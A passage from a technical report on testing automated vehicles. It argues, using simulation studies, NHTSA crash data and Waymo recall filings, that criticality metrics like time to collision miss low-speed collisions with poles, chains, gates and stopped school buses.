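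Several of the families involve only stationary objects. In one, a vending machine stands 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres free. Bulat and colleagues do not report TTC, but a car that sees the machine from 50 metres away at 30 km/h has a TTC of 6 seconds and a required deceleration of 0.7 m/s², which is benign. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo each touched the machine in all 36 of their runs, as did the rule-based program whose driving was used to train TFv6 and BridgeDrive. HiP-AD passed the machine cleanly in 20 runs, while TF++ did not try to pass it in 25. The results do not show how hard the contacts were, and many may have been scrapes.

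In another family of scenarios, fourteen different objects were tested at the same position, half a metre into the lane, with about 8 metres of road left free. TFv6 stopped and did not pass the vending machine in two of three runs, and did the same with the plastic chair, but it passed the other twelve objects every time. A metric based on distance and speed would score all fourteen almost the same. Four such stops in 42 runs is a small sample, but TFv6 also stopped in 20 of 36 runs when a vending machine and two waste bins stood together, including versions in which nothing reached into the lane. If a car stops like this on a real road, the harm depends mainly on the traffic behind it.

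The same study also gives a good reason to concentrate on critical scenarios. In two scenario families, the ego vehicle had to turn left across a stream of oncoming cars, and it should have waited at 29 of the gaps. The rule-based program waited at 13, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned systems at none. Criticality metrics for junctions are meant to flag this kind of conflict, and hitting an oncoming car is usually much worse than scraping a vending machine.

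Some failures at stationary objects are more serious than scrapes. In the Fail2Drive experiment, Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its combined score was 69.5% lower than on matching routes in familiar conditions. The score of TF++, which uses lidar, was 26.7% lower. In one run, TF++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

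The researchers also put a wall across the road, and in four of the five versions it showed a full-size picture of a road. The four best models all dropped from near-perfect scores to zero. Such walls are rare, but accidents and fallen loads do block roads, and a car that detects the blockage early needs only gentle braking. These results are the clearest simulated examples of a benign situation ending in a collision at driving speed. They do not show how often a comparable system would fail at a real blockage.

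### Whether one system's critical scenarios are critical for another

Testers want to reuse a library of critical scenarios on other driving systems and on later versions of the same system. The results of two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on whether this works.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, trained a generative model to add one vehicle to a traffic scene, choosing where it starts and where it is heading. Every vehicle then drives normally. The training rewards scenes in which the ego vehicle causes a collision or, failing that, reaches a low TTC. Wu and colleagues repeated the training for twelve combinations of ego planner and surrounding traffic, because they expected each planner to fail in its own way. They report as a limitation, without giving figures, that the training mainly finds the weaknesses of one planner and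 does not transfer to planners not used in training.

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another vehicle to provoke the ego vehicle throughout the scenario. They looked for cases where the driving system crashed even though braking or steering could still have prevented the collision. They trained the other vehicle against one controller and replayed the scenarios on three, which crashed in 89% of runs on average, and they concluded that the failures transfer between controllers.

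The studies' different designs explain much of this. In the study by Wu and colleagues, nobody drives aggressively on purpose, so a collision depends on how a particular planner handles an ordinary encounter. Ruan and colleagues push the encounter towards the physical limit, where few responses can still prevent a crash and most controllers don't find them. This fits Davis and colleagues' model of human drivers, in which almost any driver may fail in a demanding situation, but failure in an easy one depends on the individual driver's peculiarities.

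The three controllers in the ScenePilot test were also limited. Each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether a vehicle was in front. A wider test used 100 left-turn scenarios generated against CARLA's built-in autopilot.

| Driving system | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 11% |
| AIM-BEV, end-to-end with simulator data | 15% |
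| TransFuser, end-to-end with camera and lidar | 16% |
| TD3, simple learned controller | 57% |
| BehaviorAgent, rule-based | 77% |
| SAC, simple learned controller | 79% |
| PPO, simple learned controller | 88% |

The autopilot crashed least, even though the scenarios were made to defeat it. This suggests that the other systems' high crash rates partly reflect weak controllers rather than a shared flaw that the search found. An older method's scenarios made the PPO controller crash even more often, in 96% of runs. The scenarios transfer in the sense that every system crashed in some of them, but crash rates differ eightfold across systems.

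Wu and colleagues' results also show that the collision risk associated with a low TTC can differ between planners. With the same rule-based traffic, TTC fell below 3 seconds in 14.1% of the scenes tuned for a learned planner, compared with 6.3% of those tuned for a simple rule-based one. The two planners caused collisions about equally often, in 2.1% and 2.3% of scenes, because the learned planner mostly still reached its destination after a near miss. Someone who counted only low-TTC events would have rated the learned planner more than twice as dangerous. The comparison is rough because each planner faced its own set of scenes. Near-crashes among human drivers pose a similar problem, since the number of near misses per crash also varies.

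If failures in easy situations depend on the peculiarities of each system, a library of one system's benign failures should be of limited use for testing another. Systems with shared training are an important exception. TFv6 and BridgeDrive both hit the vending machine after learning from a program that also hit it, and the four best models in Fail2Drive all failed at the wall. A tester can reasonably take the scenarios where one system had benign failures and run them on others that learned from similar data, but a pass would be weak evidence that a system has no benign failures of its own.

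### Critical scenarios and their benign twins

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare critical and ordinary scenes most directly, in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They change another vehicle's motion in a traffic scene as little as possible to create a threat, such as a close cut-in, that the ego vehicle can still avoid. The unedited scene is the critical scene's "benign twin", so comparing a planner's failures on the two sets shows how much the threat adds to them.

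The experiments tested a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, on 616 critical scenarios and 559 twins. A run counts as a failure if the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The experiments compared versions of the planner that were fine-tuned (trained further) in different ways. The baseline was fine-tuned only on more of the planner's original training data.

| Data added in fine-tuning | Failures in critical scenarios | Failures in benign twins |
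|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 36.8% | 5.4% |
| Unedited scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% |
| Critical scenarios | 34.0% | 3.3% |
| Critical scenarios, with a longer following distance | 26.7% | 1.8% |

The baseline planner failed almost seven times as often in critical scenarios as in their twins, so a tester who wants to find failures quickly should choose the critical ones. But the planner still failed in 5.4% of the twins. If scenes like the twins were more than seven times as common on the road as the critical ones, they would produce more failures in total. After fine-tuning on critical scenarios, they would have to be about ten times as common to produce as many failures as the critical ones.

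These failure rates are too high for a vehicle on the road. If each scene lasts about five seconds, a rate of 5.4% means roughly one failure every minute and a half. Zeng and colleagues chose the critical test scenarios partly because the published or baseline planner failed in them or passed close to the other vehicle, which raises the baseline's failure rate in those scenarios. The twins are dense highway scenes without the added threat, not a random sample of calm driving, and they may still contain a short TTC to some other vehicle. In a separate test of Diffusion Planner and another learned planner, none of the failures in unedited scenes involved the vehicle that became the threat in the edited version, so a metric computed only for that vehicle would not capture their cause.

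The fine-tuning results support concentrating on critical scenarios, at least for this planner, because training on them also improved ordinary driving. It reduced failures by 2.8 percentage points in the critical set (a relative reduction of 8%) and by 2.1 points in the twins (a relative reduction of 39%). Adding the unedited scenes instead reduced failures in the twins only slightly and made the planner worse in the critical set.

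Part of the improvement came from more cautious driving. The planner covered about 1% less distance in the twins after fine-tuning on critical scenarios, and about 3% less when the training examples also kept a time headway of 1.5 seconds. Driving slightly slower and leaving more room prevents many kinds of collision, but it would not help a car notice an obstacle it cannot recognise.

Fine-tuning can also remove a good behavior without the developer noticing. Bulat and colleagues applied their method to a warehouse robot that had originally stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps between stacks of cartons. After fine-tuning, it drove cleanly through every passable gap but also drove into all 15 blocked ones. Tests on the passable gaps alone would have shown only the improvement and missed the new collisions.

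Zeng and colleagues also varied how hard the ego vehicle has to brake, which amounts to a test of required deceleration. In their standard scenarios with a braking vehicle ahead, the median required braking was only 0.5 m/s². On 64 such scenes, the learned planner Flow Planner failed in 13% and Diffusion Planner in 8%. The researchers then made the vehicle ahead stop completely, which raised the median to 2.0 m/s². Flow Planner's failure rate rose to 42%, but Diffusion Planner's rose only to 11%. On a second dataset, the same change raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%.

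A need for harder braking therefore predicts more failures, strongly for one planner and less consistently for the other. Both planners failed in roughly a tenth of the scenes that gentle braking would have solved, even though they receive the positions of other vehicles directly and cannot fail to detect them. These scenes are still somewhat dangerous, since a vehicle that never reacted would hit the one ahead within five seconds. The figure of 0.5 m/s² covers only the braking needed within those five seconds, and a full stop might need more.

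Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Averaged over their planners, the ego vehicle caused a collision in 0.97% of tuned scenes and 0.15% of scenes that started from recorded traffic, a ratio of about six. Much recorded driving makes a poor test because in 20% of the recordings in their dataset the ego vehicle never moves, and in 30% no other road user is within 10 metres at the start. A tester could skip most of the scenes with a stationary ego vehicle at little risk. Skipping scenes with an empty road is riskier, because a driving system can swerve needlessly or fail to detect a barrier even when no other road user is present.

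### What the simulators leave out

None of these experiments gives a rate for real roads, and their scenes leave out many of the objects that cars may hit on them. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that the leading CARLA benchmarks reuse a small set of objects and often test models on scenarios used to train them. Chains across entrances, loose debris in the lane and people beneath a car seldom appear, although real vehicles have hit chains and debris. Zeng and colleagues' generator works only with moving road users. It excludes 14 of the 37 types of pre-crash situation on the American regulator's list. These 14 types involve a single vehicle, an object, an animal or an evasive manoeuvre, and account for 28.7% of crashes.

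An object added to a simulator has to behave realistically as well as have the right shape. Bulat and colleagues tried 23 roadside objects. Two failed early checks, and seven more tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulated physics started, leaving the fourteen they used. A hanging chain would be even harder to add, because it has to bend when a car touches it and its links have to show up realistically in the simulated camera and lidar data.

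Simulated physics is least reliable after a collision. When Bulat and colleagues repeated a CARLA run with identical settings, the runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. A test of whether a car stops after hitting someone, or drives on with the person underneath, depends entirely on the simulation after impact.

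## Crash reports from robotaxi fleets and parking systems

Crash reports from public roads include crashes involving chains, debris and gate arms, which simulators tend to leave out. In the United States, companies file most of these reports because NHTSA's Standing General Order requires them to. NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021, and it now applies to about 100 named manufacturers and operators.

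### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

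For vehicles designed to do all the driving, at least under some conditions, companies have five days to report a serious crash. A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves hitting a vulnerable road user, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. For driver assistance that a person has to supervise, companies must report only serious crashes, so minor ones are missing from the data.

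Under the $1,000 rule, a robotaxi that scrapes a pole must be reported, but one that stops for no reason and gets a light bump from behind need not be. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA explains that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary one, though it acknowledges that automation can contribute to such incidents. The current rule therefore undercounts needless stops, which are among the failures most likely to occur in kinematically benign scenarios.

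Companies do not have to report mileage or near misses. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that a company may report more crashes than another because it drove many more miles. The reports give a speed and a short narrative, but usually no record of how the distances changed before the crash. Anyone who wants a time to collision (TTC) has to reconstruct it from assumed distances.

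### Stationary objects in the federal totals

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, 1,437 of which involved light vehicles. Analysts assigned each crash a type based on the narratives and the reported damage. Three of the types concern what automated vehicles run into.

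| Type of crash | Crashes | Share of light-vehicle crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle forward impact | 144 | 10% | 111 with stationary or other objects, 21 with pedestrians or animals, 12 with parked vehicles |
| Sideswipe, both vehicles going the same way | 303 | 21% | The other vehicle did the striking in 285 |
| Backing | 201 | 14% | The other vehicle did the striking in 191 |

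Stationary and other objects, such as debris, chains and gate arms, account for 77% of the forward impacts. But those 111 crashes are only 7.7% of the light-vehicle total. In about 95% of the sideswipes and backing crashes, someone else hit the automated vehicle.

The share is much larger, at 65%, if we count only the 172 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck something, which were 144 forward impacts, 18 sideswipes and 10 backing crashes. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it overstates the share of crashes with stationary or other objects, because Espeland's tables do not show which vehicle struck the other in rear-end and junction crashes. People also caused some of these crashes, since a safety driver had taken over or was already driving in half of the 18 sideswipes.

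Nearly all of this period came before the $1,000 threshold, so the totals include slight damage of every kind. Most contacts with objects were probably trivial, but Espeland quotes a report of one that was not, in which a piece of debris lodged in a car's wheel well and caught fire after the car drove on. The danger came from what the car did after the contact, which none of the usual metrics covers.

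### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and withheld the narratives in its crash reports as confidential for almost a year. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives for July 2025 to March 2026, and *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them in full. Tesla wrote the narratives itself. Each car had a safety monitor on board.

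In eight of the 17 crashes, someone else ran into the Tesla. The Tesla was standing still in six of these, four times at a red light, so a needless stop is not the obvious cause. The only reported injury was minor pain, which a safety monitor felt after an SUV hit the car from behind. In the other nine crashes, the Tesla hit something while the driving system or a remote human operator was in control.

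| What the Tesla hit | Who was driving | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden electricity pole, while reversing from a blocked alley | Driving system | 1 mph (2 km/h) |
| Kerb, while reversing into a parking space | Driving system | 2 mph (3 km/h) |
| Parked tow truck, with the side mirror | Driving system | 4 mph (6 km/h) |
| Metal chain at the entrance to a car park | Driving system | 6 mph (10 km/h) |
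| Kerb, after uneven pavement punctured a tyre | Driving system | 17 mph (27 km/h) |
| Hitch of a parked trailer, with the side mirror | Driving system | 18 mph (29 km/h) |
| Dog that ran into a junction | Driving system | 27 mph (43 km/h) |
| Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | Remote operator | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| Construction barricade | Remote operator | 9 mph (14 km/h) |

Six of the driving system's seven contacts were with stationary objects, in situations that most metrics would have rated benign. For example, a car travelling at 6 mph, 10 metres from the chain, has a TTC of 3.7 seconds and needs to brake at less than 0.4 m/s². Even these values can be computed only if the data include the chain. The car that hit it was making an unprotected left turn. A tester might well have selected such a turn because of the oncoming traffic, then recorded a pass once the car had crossed that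 traffic.

The mirror strikes depended on a few centimetres of width. A program that represents the car as a box without mirrors predicts a close pass and an infinite TTC. Kerbs are often part of the map, so a metric does not compute collisions with them. Only the collision with the dog would have produced a clearly critical score. In that case, the car slowed and steered away before hitting the dog, which then ran off.

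In May 2026, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a car park at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The crash involved the same manoeuvre and kind of object as one in Austin eight months earlier. Waymo's cars had also hit chains before the company recalled its software over such barriers. *Report 30270-6838* describes a collision at 2 mph in a car park in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023, and *Report 30270-7729* describes another at 4 mph in Santa Monica, California, in April 2024. Waymo's cars have lidar and Tesla's rely on cameras, so the problem isn't limited to one type of sensor.

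Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five crashes under remote operators by October, including one in Houston where the operator drove into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Lambert adds that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is to be expected because the database contains only crashes. More importantly, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, points out that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The driving system's own failure in those cases was getting stuck, which TTC can miss because it is infinite for a car stuck in a dead-end street.

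Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, 24 of them without a safety monitor. Many of the later crashes were also slow. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists contacts with poles and dumpsters among the incidents. But the eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, include a 53 mph collision with a passenger car and a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to hospital treatment for a minor injury.

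In September 2026, a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. No other road user was nearby, and a pothole does not usually count as a conflict partner, so time to collision (TTC) would have been infinite.

### A regulator applies the severity argument

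Tesla's Smart Summon feature lets an owner use a phone to call a parked car across a car park. The owner has to supervise it, so minor crashes fall outside the reporting order. The evidence comes from a separate investigation of about 2.6 million vehicles, which NHTSA opened in January 2025 and closed on 3 April 2026.

The closing document, NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. In two crashes, snow covered the forward cameras, the system did not detect this, and the car drove into a parked vehicle. In another incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm at a garage exit. To address the gate problem, Tesla upgraded the perception software and later added detections from a separate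 neural network, which suggests that a learned component was at least part of the cause of that problem.

In these cases, TTC to every stationary object is infinite until the car moves. If it then pulls out at 1 m/s towards a bollard half a metre away, TTC is 0.5 seconds, but the required deceleration is only 1 m/s².

NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and mild. It said they occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions and caused almost no damage beyond minor property claims. This argument from exposure and severity is reasonable here. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

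Even if the 97 crashes are a fair sample, the absence of injuries among them only rules out, with 95% confidence, an injury rate above about 3% per crash. The absence of any reported strike on a pedestrian or cyclist in millions of sessions is stronger evidence. The software may detect people better than bollards, or people may step aside and owners may stop the car in time. The second explanation would be less reassuring about a vehicle with nobody supervising it.

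### Crashes in close traffic

Automated vehicles fail around other traffic as well as around poles and chains. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 200 Avride robotaxis after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), videos show the cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them and failing to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead. The cars also hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane and failed to avoid vehicles entering it. An operator was in the driver's seat during every crash. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

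In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), attributes the problem to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres. The system could make these "with high confidence", and the operator might not have enough warning to intervene. Avride had released updates between January and March that restricted sideways movement and blocked lane changes when the system identified a conflict. The filing does not specify whether a learned component was responsible.

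TTC works best for a stopped car ahead, and it would have become critical as the gap closed. The lane changes are harder to detect with TTC, because it can stay infinite for two cars side by side until one moves over. A tester who filtered recordings by TTC could therefore have missed the lane changes, but one who tested lane changes in dense traffic would have had a good chance of finding the fault. The crashes are evidence against relying on TTC alone and support testing close encounters thoroughly.

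In the other exception, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner, and she reported minor injuries. According to CBS News, Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before impact.

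Until the girl appeared, the Waymo's lane was clear and the vehicles beside it were queuing, so a criticality metric would probably have shown no collision course. Once she appeared, every measure became extreme. If the car braked at 7.8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, it started braking about 3.2 metres before impact. At that point TTC was 0.4 seconds and the required deceleration was 8.9 m/s², more than the tyres could deliver. A child running out from between stopped cars is a standard example of a critical scenario, and any test programme built on criticality scores should include it.

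In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The collision happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Constant braking over a given distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Braking took the car from 17 mph to 6, which removed at least 17² − 6² = 253. That is more than 15² = 225, so the same braking, begun at the same spot, would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph.

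The outcome depended partly on the car's speed of 17 mph, which the system chose while the situation still scored as benign on a metric. That speed was not necessarily too fast, since no driver can slow down for every line of cars. A tester who starts the scenario when the child appears, with the speed already fixed, tests the emergency braking but not the choice of speed.

### Why so many slow contacts with stationary objects?

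When these vehicles run into something, it is often a stationary object at low speed. For any kind of hazard, the number of contacts in the database is

reported contacts = E · p · r,

where E is the number of times vehicles encounter the hazard, p is the probability of hitting it in one encounter, and r is the probability that a contact gets reported. Learned systems may be bad at avoiding stationary objects, which means a high p. Most driving is benign and takes vehicles past a great many such objects, so E may be high. The order also catches scrapes that human drivers never report, which makes r high. Finally, earlier testing may have removed other failures, lowering p for everything except stationary objects. A count of crashes gives only the product, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

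Crash counts depend heavily on which incidents are reported. To compare the federal data with human crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, excluded 25% of the records it investigated because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving or there was no crash (IIHS, 2026, comment to NHTSA). It judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than those that people typically report to the police, which left about one in six of the records it had investigated.

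Such a difference can reverse a comparison with human drivers. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, while Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. If 78% of the robotaxi crashes were also too slight for a person to report, and the human figure leaves such crashes out, the comparable robotaxi rate would be one per 260,000 miles, slightly better than the human one. Tesla's fleet may not resemble the vehicles that IIHS studied, so this is not an estimate of its safety, but differences in reporting alone could account for a fourfold gap.

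Reporting explains less about what the vehicles hit. Before June 2025, the order also covered light scrapes with moving vehicles, so a high r does not explain why stationary objects stand out among the things that automated vehicles struck. Since then, reporting has explained slightly more, because the order no longer covers some minor collisions between vehicles but still covers all those with poles. Researchers could measure r for human drivers using naturalistic driving studies, which can record scrapes that nobody reports.

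Exposure must matter too, since robotaxis pick up and drop off passengers at kerbs and in car parks all day. Operators could measure how much it matters by using fleet logs to count how often their cars come close to a chain, a gate arm or a pole. Without such counts, a car that hits one chain in ten and a car that hits one in 10,000 can produce the same crash report. One crash is too few to calculate a rate, but the Dallas crash hints at the worse end of that range, because the Teslas there can't have met many chains by May. Electrek cites a count of only seven active cars in the service, which had launched in April.

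Counting encounters would also let investigators test for a weakness specific to automated vehicles. If these vehicles hit stationary objects more often per encounter than human drivers do, but hit moving vehicles less often, high exposure could not explain the difference. The repeated chain strikes and the software changes after the Smart Summon incidents suggest that thin or movable barriers are a weakness. The remote operators' crashes are a reason for caution, because people with a limited view also hit stationary objects. To blame a learned component, investigators would need the car's internal record of whether it detected the object and what path it planned.

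If earlier testing removed most failures in traffic before launch, older software versions should hit moving vehicles far more often than newer ones, while contacts with stationary objects should have fallen less. Avride's crashes may show a fleet before that work is complete, but one company's record is not enough to establish a trend. If this explanation is right, it counts both for and against criticality metrics, because they would have helped developers fix the more dangerous failures, and the remaining failures would be those the metrics rank low.

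Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, codes for the type of damage and a label showing which reporting rule applied to each crash. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It argued that mileage reporting would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it can request such figures in an investigation. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give researchers another chance to ask for these data. Mileage would improve comparisons between fleets, but it would not separate exposure from weakness, because a mile of motorway and a mile of car parks contain very different numbers of chains.

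## Recall filings: poles, gates, school buses, floods and closed ramps

Crash reports record what a car hit, and recall filings often add some account of how the crash happened. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, American law requires it to tell NHTSA what the defect is, how it was discovered and how it will be fixed. For a robotaxi fleet, the fix is usually a software update, so the vehicle counts in these filings show how many cars ran the software, not how many malfunctioned. Several of Waymo's filings from 2024 to 2026, which give the company's own version of events, concern kinematically benign scenarios.

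### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
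- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over beside it.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A driving system needs some estimate of this kind because its sensors also detect drifting bags and twigs, and braking hard for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it.

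A simple rule shows what a wrong score can do. Waymo's actual rule is not public and is surely more complicated. Suppose the planner avoids an object only if

p · D > C,

where p is the probability of hitting it, D is the damage score and C is the cost of avoiding it, in delay and discomfort. With a C of 1 and a correct D of 100 for a pole, the car steers clear as soon as the chance of contact exceeds 1%. If perception sets D at 0.5, then p · D is at most 0.5, and the car never steers clear, even when contact is certain. It has located the pole correctly, and TTC is falling towards zero, but neither fact changes the decision.

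Like the planner, a tester who selects scenarios by criticality estimates harm, ignores whatever falls below a threshold, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct a wrong estimate. The errors can compound if the tester takes severity from the system's own damage score. A pull-over beside the pole then looks harmless, and the tester leaves it out of the test set. Even if the scenario is included and the car hits the pole, the tester will rate the collision as trivial. The tester needs an estimate of harm that doesn't come from the system, such as a label recording that the object is a rigid post.

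The last condition on Waymo's list causes the most trouble for criticality metrics. A dustbin next to the pole might have prevented the crash, because the car would have avoided the bin. A conflict-based metric would usually rank the alley with the bin as more critical than the alley without it, so a tester who followed that ranking would run the version in which the fault stays hidden.

The four conditions tend to occur together in alleys, where poles stand in the roadway, there may be no kerb to map, and little else is nearby. If each condition held independently in one stop out of ten, all four would hold in one stop out of 10,000. If an alley guaranteed the missing edge and the absence of other objects, and the other two conditions remained as likely as before, all four would hold in one alley stop out of 100.

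Two of the six ways a scenario can get a low score apply here. First, while the car drives straight along the alley, its predicted path misses the pole, so TTC is infinite until the car turns. Second, once it turns towards the pole, its low speed keeps the required deceleration small. Testing pull-overs at many points beside many poles would have caught the fault if any contact with a fixed object counted as a failure, whatever the estimated damage. Checking the car's path against a map of drivable space would also work, but not with Waymo's own map, which lacked the road edge.

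Low speed is not among the four conditions, and Waymo mentions a pull-over only as an example of how the pole might come to be in the car's path. The mild outcome in Phoenix therefore does not show that the fault could only produce mild outcomes, though a defender of criticality metrics can fairly say that such a slow collision deserved few tests. Poles inside the boundaries of a fast road are also uncommon, which limits the risk. Waymo changed the software and added hard edges to the map, and every affected car had both by 6 June, four days before the company filed.

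### Gates and chains

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. NHTSA cited seven of the collisions in a May 2024 request for information, and Waymo later reported the other nine.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. These failures call for different tests. If the system never detected a chain, the chain is missing from the list of tracked objects, and a tester needs recordings in which someone has labelled it. If the system detected the chain but treated it as something it could drive through, a metric that includes static objects gives the chain an unremarkable score, kept down by the car's low speed. A closed-loop test that fails the car for any contact would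 catch both faults.

Gates are a further difficulty because they move. NHTSA described the objects as "stationary and semi-stationary". If a gate arm is up when the tester scores the scene, the road is clear, and a motion model that extends only the paths of road users does not predict that the arm will come down three seconds later. The tester has to include the arm's movement in the scenario.

Waymo finished updating its fleet's software two years after the first collision on NHTSA's list. The company says its own safety processes had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement, and that updates were in progress when NHTSA opened its investigation. It claims only that the final update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December 2024, while that update was still reaching the fleet, and the filing does not include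 the car's software version.

### Passing a stopped school bus

In Texas and other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, explains the mechanism more fully than the other filings do.

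Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble until the company released software on 20 August 2025 with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly detect that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions.

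TTC does not register a risk here because the bus is stationary and the car's path runs past it. No collision is predicted, so the required deceleration is zero. The law exists because a child may step out from behind the bus, but until one does, no road user is on a collision course with the car. A tester who scored runs on progress and near misses might have preferred the faulty release, since it waited less.

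A traffic-rule check finds the fault at once:

v(t) = 0 from the moment the car stops until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm,

where v(t) is the car's speed. The check involves no threshold and no estimate of danger. A developer could apply it to every simulated encounter with a stopped bus, for every new release, and this fault arrived with a release. NHTSA treated the matter the same way. The document that opened its investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes the problem as traffic safety violations.

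Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about software updates. Those five are weaker evidence that the correction failed than NHTSA's data, because the last cars were not updated until twelve days after the letter. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It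 Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent its remote assistance centre the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. A simulation in which the remote agent always answers correctly would have missed this failure. The rule check has to apply to the vehicle's actions, including those a person tells it to take.

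### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch that was too deep to cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed and kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo describes the risk as loss of vehicle control.

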